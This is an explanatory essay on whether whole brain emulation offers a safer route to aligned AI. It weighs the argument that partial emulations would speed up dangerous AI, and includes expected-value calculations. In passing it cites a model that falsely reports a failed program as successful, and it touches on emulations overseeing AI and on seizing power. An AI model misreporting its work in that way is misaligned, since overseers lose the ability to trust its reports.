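# Brain emulation and AI alignment: does any safe route avoid a dangerous intermediate stage?

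## What is whole brain emulation, and why might it be safer than other advanced AI?

Whole brain emulation (WBE), also called uploading, would use a computer program to reproduce the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would, including over long periods. Nobody has yet achieved it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out the standard version of the idea. Engineers would scan one brain in great detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer. If all went well, the program would have the memories, habits and character of the person whose brain was scanned.

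*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons people want whole brain emulation: basic science, quicker testing of psychiatric and neurological treatments, and a possible route to AI that shares human values. The last of these has drawn people who worry about advanced AI.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one receives signals from many others and, if these add up to enough, fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to further neurons. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire and others make it less likely, and the strength of the effect varies widely. These strengths change with experience, and neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity,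 and without them a brain could not learn or form lasting memories.

NIH, the US government's medical research agency, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons with more than 100 trillion connections between them. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and connections. Scientists have completed the fruit fly's, which has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons.

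Making a connectome destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

### Scanning a brain and knowing its rules

A connectome is far from an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom say an emulator needs both a database of the low-level facts about one brain and knowledge of the "local update rules" that govern how the brain's state changes from moment to moment. Having only the database would be like having a photograph of a chessboard without knowing how the pieces move. You could see where every piece stands, but you couldn't continue the game.

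Scanning currently supplies only some of the facts needed to emulate a brain. Electron microscopy shows the shapes of neurons and where they connect. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that it shows very little about molecules, such as the chemicals that carry signals across a synapse or the channels that help determine how easily a cell fires. Modellers therefore also want recordings from living brains, so that they can adjust each model neuron until it behaves like the real one.

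Some of the rules govern how a neuron turns incoming signals into firing, which takes milliseconds. Others govern how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes, days and years. These slower rules are the basis of learning and lasting memory, and "update rules" in the narrow sense refers only to them. A program that had only the fast rules might respond like the original brain for a few seconds, but it could not learn or form lasting memories.

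Another difference between the two tasks is that a scan describes one person's brain, while the rules are presumably much the same in everybody. Whoever works out the rules has therefore learned something general about how brains produce intelligence.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that the builders of an emulation could get by with surprisingly little understanding of the brain. They would mostly need to know how each piece of the brain is organised and how it responds to signals, rather than why it is organised that way. For example, if synchronised waves of activity bind our concepts together, a correct model of the neurons would produce the waves whether or not the modellers knew what the waves were for. But Sandberg and Bostrom also write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", since researchers need theories to recognise which data matter and to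 test their models. This matters for safety because an understanding of why brains are intelligent would be useful to someone building another kind of AI.

WBE also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which the details don't matter. Computers have such a level, since a programmer can reproduce what a chip computes without modelling the currents inside it. If brains lack one, as turbulent fluids do, WBE is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most experts guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, but nobody has settled the question since.

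### Copying and imitating

Sandberg and Bostrom chose the word "emulation" to exclude mere imitation, and they define the difference mathematically. Their definition starts with a system whose state x(t) changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal process also matches, meaning that F is the same rule as f after a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard that accepts errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

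Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. The same presumably goes for values, so a program that imitates a kind person in familiar situations may do something unkind in an unfamiliar one.

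### Four kinds of brain-like and unbrain-like AI

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) sorts the main routes to advanced AI by what they take from the brain. Whole brain emulation (WBE) takes everything that matters about one particular brain. No real example exists, but a hypothetical one is a program built from the scanned brain of a retired schoolteacher. It would remember her pupils, learn Portuguese about as fast as she would have, and a year later still treat people the way she did.

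Neuromorphic AI uses principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. (Engineers also use the word for a separate subject, brain-like computer chips.) Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, cites Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has described collecting brain data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm". An AI that ran on such an algorithm would be neuromorphic.

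De novo AI, such as today's language models, is designed or trained without copying a brain. Language models write much as people do, but their architecture is unlike the brain's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or wing muscles.

Partial brain emulation (PBE) is any program, or the knowledge to build one, that reproduces some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a whole person. Sandberg and Bostrom used the phrase for models of subsystems or small volumes of brain. Benson-Tilsen extends it to methods and tools, and includes even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

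One modest example is a fruit fly model that a group at UC Berkeley published in 2024. According to Schons, the group fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and used the fly's wiring diagram to simulate how the activity spread. The model computed each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strengths of its connections, and whether those connections encouraged or suppressed firing. The results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. It did not learn, fly or sing, and the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. A working model of how the human cortex learns might be dangerous in a way that a model of a fly's feeding circuit is not.

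### AGI, alignment and the order of inventions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. A finished whole brain emulation would count as AGI, since it could do whatever the emulated person could, and a fast computer might let it work much faster.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue aims that people would endorse, while capabilities research tries to make them able to do more. For example, training a model to write longer programs is capabilities work. If the model reports success when its program has failed, finding out why and correcting that behavior is alignment work.

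Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, to change the order in which they arrive. The rationale is that people can seldom prevent a technology permanently, but can sometimes influence which comes first. For instance, it would be better to have a vaccine before somebody engineers the virus. Eth applies this reasoning to WBE, and wants faster progress towards it only if that makes WBE arrive earlier relative to neuromorphic AI.

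### The hope

The safety case for emulation starts from the difficulty of getting human values into de novo AI. Eth asks how anyone could explicitly specify fairness or happiness. Developers of language models have since trained them on human text and human feedback instead of writing the values out. This makes values easier to convey, but establishing whether the model has adopted them remains difficult.

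A faithful copy of a decent person would avoid this problem, because the person's values would be copied along with everything else in the brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon told a conference audience that emulations "have our values." Benson-Tilsen thinks that research towards WBE does harm, but accepts that a program that is basically a human would be an aligned general intelligence, because humans are aligned with human values.

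Eth adds other reasons why emulation might be safer. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so a slightly faulty emulation might still be all right, but there is no reason to expect this of a slightly faulty de novo AI. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in humans. The brain's tangled design would probably also slow an emulation's attempts to improve itself, leaving more time to intervene. He also argues that a first emulation of roughly human ability could hardly seize power, since billions of humans have failed to do so. This last reason seems the weakest, because an emulation's owner could run many copies at high speed.

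The hope depends on copying a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. Eth places a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and WBE. Because a generic emulation would not be a copy of any one person, its makers could not vouch for its character by pointing to the original. Some doubt the hope even for an exact copy. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* reminds readers that humans can be selfish and cruel, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) rates the whole safety case as weak.

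### Salamon's three mechanisms

Many who liked the idea thought that de novo AI, free of the brain's constraints, would probably overtake emulations, and hoped that emulated people would manage that step better than biological people could. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, made the case in a single paragraph, the abstract for a talk at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence. The talk was joint work with Carl Shulman. According to MIRI (2014), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, both were then on its staff, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

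The abstract opens with an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where "the vast majority" believed that WBE would allow a safer entrance to AGI. Salamon doesn't give figures or the wording of the question, and people who attend such a workshop are hardly representative of experts. The poll suggests little more than that the hope was common in one small community.

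She then offers three mechanisms. A project could draw on existing knowledge of human psychology, and it could decide well in advance whom to emulate. It could also prepare institutions for the emulations using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give self-interested people reason to behave well. In the talk she added that a project could test the same emulation repeatedly from the same starting point, though she allowed that moral objections might prevent this.

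Emulations could also help supervise later, less humanlike AI systems. A human overseer may struggle to keep up with an AI that thinks at the speed of a computer. Emulations are software, so they could run at high speed and in many copies, and a thousand fast copies of a careful overseer would have a better chance of monitoring such systems.

The remaining mechanism is a change in how AI researchers make progress. They can try to understand what they are building, or they can use large amounts of computing power to find what works by trial and error. Human brains run at a fixed speed while computers get faster, so the second method keeps getting easier relative to the first. Emulated researchers would speed up along with the computers, so they could do far more thinking per unit of computing power. Salamon expected this to favour deep theoretical understanding over brute force.

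In the talk, she supposes that the leading project is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it had enough hardware to run its emulations at a thousand times the speed of human thought, those four years would give it four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures.

All of this assumes that a finished emulation already exists. Salamon told the audience that whether WBE could come first was "the part that I'm most uncertain about", because its three main inputs (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI.

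In a later paper, Eth explains why that is worrying. He plots an AI's expected safety against its similarity to a human brain, as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first, because making de novo AI more brain-like makes it messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Neuromorphic AI sits near the bottom. Safety rises above its starting level only when the system is close to a full copy of a brain, because compassion and the rest of human motivation are then copied too. The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements. But if it is even roughly right, work toward the safest kind of AI could produce the most dangerous kind along the way, which raises the question of whether anyone can finish an emulation without first making something dangerous.

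## What does the parallel with AI alignment research claim?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that nobody can finish a brain emulation without first making something dangerous. In his 2026 case against emulation research, he compares it with alignment research. He believes that people trying to make advanced AI safe learned things about intelligence that capabilities researchers then used, but still don't know how to make a safe AGI. He expects people trying to copy a human brain to end up in much the same position.

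He calls it "expropriation" when capabilities researchers use results that somebody else produced for another purpose. Using a method from a published paper counts, even without theft or bad faith.

### The four premises

The argument needs four premises, and each has a counterpart in alignment research.

| Premise | Brain emulation | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress is gradual | Scientists gain access to the brain's anatomy, activity and algorithms bit by bit | Researchers come to understand intelligence bit by bit |
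| 2. Powerful parts come before the whole | Anyone close to a whole emulation can already reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent | Nobody can understand AGI well enough to align it without learning new things about how AGI works |
| 3. Others take up the parts | AI developers add the parts, or the methods for making them, to their own systems | The knowledge gets out to people working on capabilities |
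| 4. The last steps are hard | Some aspects of the brain, including ones that make people humane, stay out of reach for a long time | Neither public nor private research has found out how to align an AGI |

Benson-Tilsen expects gradual progress, but he describes an alternative in which a project spends the first 95% of its time designing and building a scanner, without collecting any brain data, and then gets all the data at once. Nobody could take any knowledge of the brain from such a project until it was nearly finished. He considers this possible but very unlikely.

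The argument depends mostly on the claim that powerful parts come before the whole, which he calls "order-dependency" in the case of alignment. He defends this claim with a dilemma. If a project's results would be no use to somebody building AI, the project can't be very far along, because a human mind running on a computer would be very powerful. If the results would be useful, somebody will use them to build AI.

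One commenter objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly enough without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen replied that the emulation plan assumes otherwise, because an emulated person can rescue humanity from AI only if brains can do something that the companies' systems can't yet do. Whoever finishes the emulation must have put that ability into a computer before then. This reply seems right against people who want emulations to outthink AI. It works less well against those who want emulations mainly because they would be trustworthy, since a trustworthy overseer might be useful without any ability that AI lacks.

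Benson-Tilsen names a second group that would take up the parts, Astera Neuro, whose plan and funding he describes as similar to Flourish's. He does not claim that AI has borrowed much from neuroscience so far.

The last steps are hard because a copy of a brain must be accurate in a great many respects before it shares a person's values, but it could be useful long before that. Where data about the brain ran out, researchers would be tempted to fill the gap by training the model until it worked. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to be human, so it would probably become capable faster than it became human.

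Benson-Tilsen says that alignment researchers who kept away from anything resembling AGI did not discover how to align it, and probably couldn't have. Others worked publicly on deep learning or on theories of powerful agents. He thinks they have also failed, and have meaningfully sped up AI capabilities in the process. Whether their work sped up capabilities is a factual question, and a field's failure so far is only weak evidence about how hard its last steps are.

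The argument about emulation could hold even if this account of alignment research is wrong, because an emulation project would still have to model neurons before it could model a person. The comparison mainly supplies a precedent for the third premise, in which well-meaning people apparently failed to keep their results from being useful to others.

Benson-Tilsen's argument is also about a goal rather than particular experiments. He thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, and he is unsure which kinds of brain research would help AI. His "trick" for setting this uncertainty aside is to talk about projects that aim at a whole brain emulation, because a project that succeeded must have made whichever discoveries turn out to matter.

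Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with him about projects whose goal is a true human emulation. But Byrnes objects that the argument is too generic. He would rather ask what each piece of research is, what it makes possible and what people could learn from it than whether it counts as a partial emulation.

### Solving between 5% and 95% of the problems

Benson-Tilsen writes that it would be great for a project to solve approximately all of the problems, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them "would be quite bad". These percentages are shares of the work, not probabilities, and he doesn't derive them from data.

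The idea is that a project that has solved less than about 5% of the problems has little that anyone would want to take. Past about 95%, it has something close to a person, who might be able to help. In between, it has results that could make AI more capable but no such person to help reduce the danger. Benson-Tilsen calls this a "knee curve", in which the value of the research stays below zero until the very end and then rises sharply. Eth's J-shaped curve is similar, but it compares finished systems by how brain-like they are, whereas the knee curve follows one research programme over time.

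He thinks a programme that makes serious progress is much more likely to stop partway than to finish. Even one that finishes must first spend years in the harmful range, and other people keep whatever they took during those years.

The figures are weak because they give every problem equal weight. A project that solved 40% of the problems by getting very good at preserving and slicing brain tissue might give AI developers almost nothing, while one that solved 10%, including how the cortex learns, might give them a great deal. The percentages are best read as shorthand for the claim that getting most of the way to emulation is worse than not starting.

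### Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov in 2012

People were comparing the two kinds of research long before Benson-Tilsen's post. The Singularity Institute, where Salamon worked, held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit and later published a short report on it. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. They still advised against speeding up emulation technology, because that would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. The report acknowledged that its method of collecting these opinions had many shortcomings.

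In the online discussion of the report in 2012, Wei Dai asked whether the same reasoning also counted against speeding up de novo AI, and the reply was that it did. Dai is a computer engineer with a long record in cryptography, AI safety and decision theory, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*. It seemed really hard to him to advance "friendly" AI, the usual term at the time for aligned AI, without also advancing unfriendly AI. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it seemed to help both kinds equally.

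Dai thought that work on decision theory, a branch of philosophy, could help someone build a dangerous machine. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. He saw reason to think that AIXI would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to make it practical hadn't realised this. Working out the right theory might therefore remove an obstacle for them. He thought the choices of his own small circle could make a real difference because so few people were working on decision theory for AI.

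The only safe topics he could see within friendly AI were ethics and metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophy makes progress), and these were hard to speed up with money. He knew much less about emulation, but his naive guess was that it offered more topics that wouldn't contribute much to neuromorphic AI.

Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that decision theory could not be separated from the theory of friendly AI. He argued that thinking about decisions had clarified what beliefs and preferences are, and that anyone who wants an AI to respect human preferences needs to know this. If everyone stopped developing the theory, he wrote, "we lose automatically". Dai answered that he only wanted to wait until emulation or another way of raising human intelligence arrived, unless it became clear that building AI from scratch was much easier and there was no choice.

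Nesov doubted that waiting would help. Emulated researchers would have more time to think about friendly AI, but every other AI project would gain time too, unless people who cared about safety happened to control the emulations. Dai thought that this later race would at least be fairer. Friendly AI is much harder to build than AI in general, so its supporters would need a large lead before emulation, but might need only a small one in a race to emulation. Dai added that the winner would have no strong reason to rush into building AGI. Nesov replied that stupidity could still lead the winner to rush.

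In a related discussion, Dai described why it is difficult to stick to the safe topics. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which problems are safe, and one problem leads to another. Somebody who wants an AI to act on human preferences has to ask what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to how to reason about unproved mathematical facts. Dai wrote that he was having trouble getting even himself to stop. Later, somebody noticed that he was due to attend a MIRI workshop and asked whether he wasn't worried about making the problem worse. He answered that he was human, had conflicting motives, and was really curious about where the participants would take decision theory.

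Dai's worry about alignment research is similar to Benson-Tilsen's, but his guess about emulation is the opposite. According to another comment from these discussions, if friendly AI is feasible, then unfriendly de novo AI is almost certainly feasible too. But if a high-fidelity emulation is feasible, the chance that neuromorphic AI is feasible within a relevant period might be only about 0.5, because a large number of simulated neurons may not produce general intelligence without a brain scan to show how to arrange them. If this is right, the parallel is imperfect and favors emulation over alignment research. Both estimates are guesses, though, and Dai said he was speaking as an outsider to emulation.

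### Is the dangerous stage unavoidable, and does that settle the matter?

It is easy to run together three claims about the dangerous stage:

- No route round it is logically possible.
- No route round it is practical.
- Attempting the journey does more harm than good.

Benson-Tilsen rejects the claim that a safe route is logically impossible. He describes a scenario he calls "logically coherent", in which a scanner records every atom in a brain and a computer simulates them all. The owners of these machines could copy a person while understanding nothing about how the brain works, and if the copy failed, they could end the project without telling anyone what they had found.

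He thinks no route is practical. A real project couldn't simulate every atom, so it would need shortcuts. These would require models of neurons, tests on small pieces of brain and some understanding of which details matter. Even a team that only copied would have to develop tools that could copy a small piece of cortex as easily as a whole brain. He admits that he gives little argument that pure copying would fail, but he points out that people who think emulation is feasible usually say so because they have a more efficient method in mind.

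He also holds that the attempt does net harm, at least "by default". But this doesn't follow from the lack of a practical route that avoids the dangerous stage. A surgeon may have no practical way to do major heart surgery without a general anaesthetic, which carries some risk. Whether to operate still depends on how dangerous the anaesthetic is, how likely the operation is to work, and how ill the patient will be without surgery.

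Conversely, emulation research might do harm on balance even if a safe route exists, because most projects would miss it or choose something faster. Showing that the route exists would then be of little use without some way to keep projects on it.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows what else the claim of net harm requires. Let s be the chance that a project fully succeeds, and d the chance that it reaches the dangerous stage and stalls there. Let B be how much success would reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction, and h how much reaching the dangerous stage would raise it. A project that neither succeeds nor stalls at the dangerous stage fails too early to affect this risk.

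If there is no way round the dangerous stage, successful projects pass through it too. The expected harm is therefore (s + d) × h, and the expected benefit is s × B. The project helps only if the benefit is larger, which means that

s / (s + d) > h / B.

The left-hand side is the chance that a project that reaches the dangerous stage will finish. The right-hand side compares the harm of reaching that stage with the benefit of finishing.

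Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the dangerous stage adds 2 percentage points of risk (h = 0.02) and success removes 40 (B = 0.4). The threshold is then 5%, the minimum chance of finishing that a project needs once it reaches the dangerous stage. Now suppose that d = 0.5. If s = 0.02, the chance of finishing is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%, and the project adds about 0.24 percentage points of risk on average. If s = 0.05, the chance is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, and the project removes about 0.9 percentage points.

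With these numbers, the same project is harmful at a 2% chance of success and helpful at 5%. Probably no one can estimate the odds of emulating a human brain precisely enough to tell those two apart. A larger h would make the answer clearer. If reaching the dangerous stage added 10 percentage points of risk instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 25%, and both versions of the project would fall well below it.

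Benson-Tilsen doesn't give a calculation like this, but he seems to think B is large, since he says an emulated person or group might have "a solid shot" at ending the acute risk from unaligned AGI. A large B lowers the threshold, so his conclusion depends on success being very unlikely compared with stalling, on partial emulations being very dangerous, or on both.

Others think B is small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending on emulation before AGI arrives would reduce risk by about 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars. Most of that reduction comes from a scenario where emulations can somehow reduce the risk a great deal and a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

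But a moratorium would probably raise h as well. Benson-Tilsen argues that a long pause would be hard to maintain because people would keep discovering powerful algorithms through theory and small experiments, which are hard to monitor. Emulation research would be another source of such discoveries. Without a moratorium, AI companies might reach AGI first whatever neuroscientists do. Partial emulations would then add little danger, and a finished emulation would come too late to help. Emulation could therefore do the most good in the same circumstances in which a partial emulation could do a lot of harm.

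### When Benson-Tilsen would be wrong

Benson-Tilsen says that his opinions are mostly recent, that he isn't remotely close to being an expert in neuroscience, and that he hasn't put much effort into looking for an emulation plan that would answer his objections. He also names several conditions under which his conclusion would fail, most of which amount to changing one of the four quantities in the formula.

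- Emulation might be fairly easy, or there might be a direct jump to it from almost nothing. This would raise s relative to d.
- AI developers might find partial emulations much harder to use than he expects, which would lower h.
- Flourish, Astera Neuro or another group might already have worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms without yet having turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little to add to the danger, and it might be worth racing to finish one.
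- A frozen emulation, which reproduces the brain's electrical activity but can't learn, might be both useful and pretty easy to make. That would offer some of the benefit without exposing the update rules.
- Some parts of the work might do good on their own. His example is mapping connections without trying to work out how the brain learns, which he says he believes in "a little bit".
- Some combinations of beliefs about the wider strategic situation would make a crash project reasonable even if everything else he argues is true.

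If another group had already found the algorithms, emulation research could be easier to defend, which is odd because the world would also be more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the existence of groups trying to find them is enough to excuse the research now. Flourish and Astera Neuro are still looking, and a talented emulation team could help them succeed.

### The same formula for alignment research

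In alignment research, s is the chance that a line of work leads to an AGI people can use safely, and d is the chance that it reveals how to build more capable AI and then stalls. B is the risk that a solution would remove, and h is the risk from speeding up capabilities.

Here h may be quite small, because thousands of other people are trying to make AI more capable and would often have found the same thing soon afterwards. If, again with made-up numbers, the research adds only half a percentage point of risk and B is still 0.4, the threshold falls to 1.25%. A programme with s = 0.02 and d = 0.5, which was harmful in the case of emulation, would now be worth pursuing. The parallel therefore needs care, because two kinds of research can share all four premises even though one is harmful and the other is worth pursuing.

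Nesov had a more basic reason for thinking that h might be small. If a catastrophe is going to happen anyway unless somebody solves the problem, making it happen sooner doesn't make it more likely. He recalled estimating about a 97% chance of never getting a friendly AI if nobody worked on the theory before emulation arrived, and 95% if people did. So research could raise the danger in any given decade and still improve the overall odds, in his view by about 2 percentage points.

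Dai thought this left out the other ways to reach a good outcome. If open research on friendly AI brings unfriendly AI sooner, it also reduces the chance that emulation or human intelligence enhancement arrives in time, and h should include that reduction.

Research that helps friendly AI proportionally more can still add more to the chance of unfriendly AI. Another comment in these discussions gave a hypothetical case in which work on decision theory made friendly AI ten times as likely and unfriendly AI only 1.1 times as likely. If the original chances were, for example, 0.1% and 50%, the work would add 0.9 percentage points to the chance of friendly AI and 5 points to the chance of unfriendly AI. Anyone who appeals to differential technological development needs to consider absolute as well as proportional changes.

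Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how much to trust such an estimate for a particular project. Byrnes thinks the penalty for speeding up AI should be "high but not infinite", and that people should examine each proposal sceptically without ruling it out in advance. Benson-Tilsen puts much more weight on the track record. He argues that many people have said they were speeding up AI a little in return for a lot of safety, and that the results have been bad, partly because funders couldn't tell which claims were true. He compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, and says a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere.

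Benson-Tilsen applies this to his own work too. Byrnes pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had co-written a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Byrnes said that publishing it must have carried at least some risk of speeding up AI. Benson-Tilsen agreed, though he said his part in the paper had been small, and that in hindsight it probably shouldn't have come out.

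## Why would partial emulations come before a whole one?

The argument against emulation research assumes that scientists will gain access to the brain bit by bit. Benson-Tilsen defends this assumption by listing ways some brains, and some parts of a brain, are easier to study than others. A human emulation needs both the easy and the hard parts, but methods that work on the easy parts should produce results years before anyone can handle the hard ones.

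### Size, depth and detail

The most obvious difference is size. The table compares the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Its neuron counts come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary of their report.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All, in about ten datasets | About half |
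| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

Mapping an animal's wiring and recording its brain activity haven't advanced together. Researchers have mapped all of the fly's wiring but not the zebrafish's, though they can record activity from a larger share of the zebrafish's brain. They don't yet have a complete wiring map and complete activity recordings for any animal.

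Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep light microscopes can image. Two-photon microscopes, which film neurons that glow when active, can resolve about a micrometre but image only about a millimetre into the brain. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but its finest resolution is around 100 micrometres. In mouse cortex, a cube that wide holds roughly 120 neurons and half a million synapses, and the scanner gives one reading for all of them. Electron microscopes can resolve single synapses at any depth, but only in slices of dead tissue.

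Methods that record many neurons at once tend to be slow. Most recordings of large populations track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, and they often take only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to pick out individual pulses in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes record every pulse, but only from a few hundred to a few thousand neurons along their path. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because the obstacles are physical.

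Brain regions also differ in how far a discovery about one piece carries over to the rest. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes describes the cortex as running one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, but he thinks the innate drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons, each doing something different, such as tracking loneliness. By his count, specialists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all at that rate would take centuries. If he is right, researchers could understand how people learn long before they understand why people care about each other.

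### Milliseconds, hours and weeks

Timescale is the most important difference. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Scientists have had equations for this response for decades and have checked them against recordings, but they still disagree about how much detail a model needs. Dividing each neuron into many compartments, to capture what happens along its branches, takes about a hundred times as much computing as treating it as a single point.

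Synapses also change on several timescales. Over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, a busy synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker. Over minutes to hours, experience can change its strength for much longer. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and prune old ones, which changes the wiring. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, each slower process depends on more complicated molecular machinery and is less well understood than the last.

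The slower processes also seem less tolerant of errors than the brain's fast electrical activity. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that the fast activity can withstand errors. But benzodiazepines impair memory formation, antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a night without sleep interferes with storing the previous day's memories. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore talk sensibly at first and then drift, a bit like someone who has taken a drug for a long time.

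A frozen emulation, which has the fast rules but can't learn, is therefore a natural stopping point. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation are nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, several types of cell and activity on the timescale of neural firing. They don't require plasticity, so the first program to meet this standard could be a partial emulation in Benson-Tilsen's sense, and its makers could still fairly announce that they had emulated a brain.

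### Two petabytes and no learning rules

How much would a scan of a human brain have to record? *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a rough estimate. It puts the number of synapses at 170 trillion and allows about 100 bits for each, enough to describe which neurons it joins, where it sits on the receiving neuron, what type it is and how strong it is. That gives

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2 petabytes.

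A byte is eight bits, and a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes. Storing another 1,000 bits for each neuron, for properties such as its firing threshold, would add only half a percent to the total. The figure of 100 bits is a guess, but a sensible one, because identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, which leaves 64 for everything else.

The finished description of a person's brain wiring would take up 2 petabytes, which could fit on about a hundred large hard drives. The raw images would take up around half a million times as much space.

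It may also be incomplete. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) counts ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags on proteins as part of the brain's state. If these matter, storing the state will take more than 2 petabytes. The larger problem is that even a complete description of the state would leave out the rules for how it changes.

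In Sandberg and Bostrom's equation, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), x is the state of the brain, I is its input, and f is the set of rules that turns one state into the next. A scan measures only x, at one moment. To work out f, researchers need to know the states of the same neurons at two different times and the inputs that arrived in between. A destructive scan can't supply this because it leaves no brain to measure a second time.

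An electron microscope image can show that a synapse is unusually large, but not whether it grew last week because its two neurons kept firing together or has been large for years. Scientists could compare trained and untrained animals to find average differences, but they would still not see any particular synapse change. Light microscopes can image the same spot in a living brain repeatedly, but only near the surface and in less detail than an electron microscope. MRI averages over so many neurons that many different rules for how synapses change would fit the results.

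That leaves experiments on neurons grown in a dish. Researchers would stimulate the cells, destroy them at chosen times and read out their molecules, building a long list of cases that each record a neuron's type, starting state, inputs and resulting state. Nobody knows how long the list must be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from neurons in a brain. Simulating the molecules instead would currently cost at least a thousand times as much per measurement.

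Scanning and working out the rules are separate projects with different equipment and difficulties, so they are very unlikely to finish at the same time.

### The worm

Wiring alone is not enough to emulate a brain. The roundworm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome for nearly forty years, yet it did not become the first successful emulation. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, point out that signals in real worms spread differently than the anatomy suggests.

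The best-known recent model is BAAIWorm, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism as of 2026. Its builders took the wiring from the connectome, tuned the connection strengths so that the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms, and then connected the model to a simulated body. The simulated worm moves much like a real one, but it can't learn because its connection strengths stay fixed while it runs. It also isn't a copy of any particular worm.

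### What fly wiring can do without training

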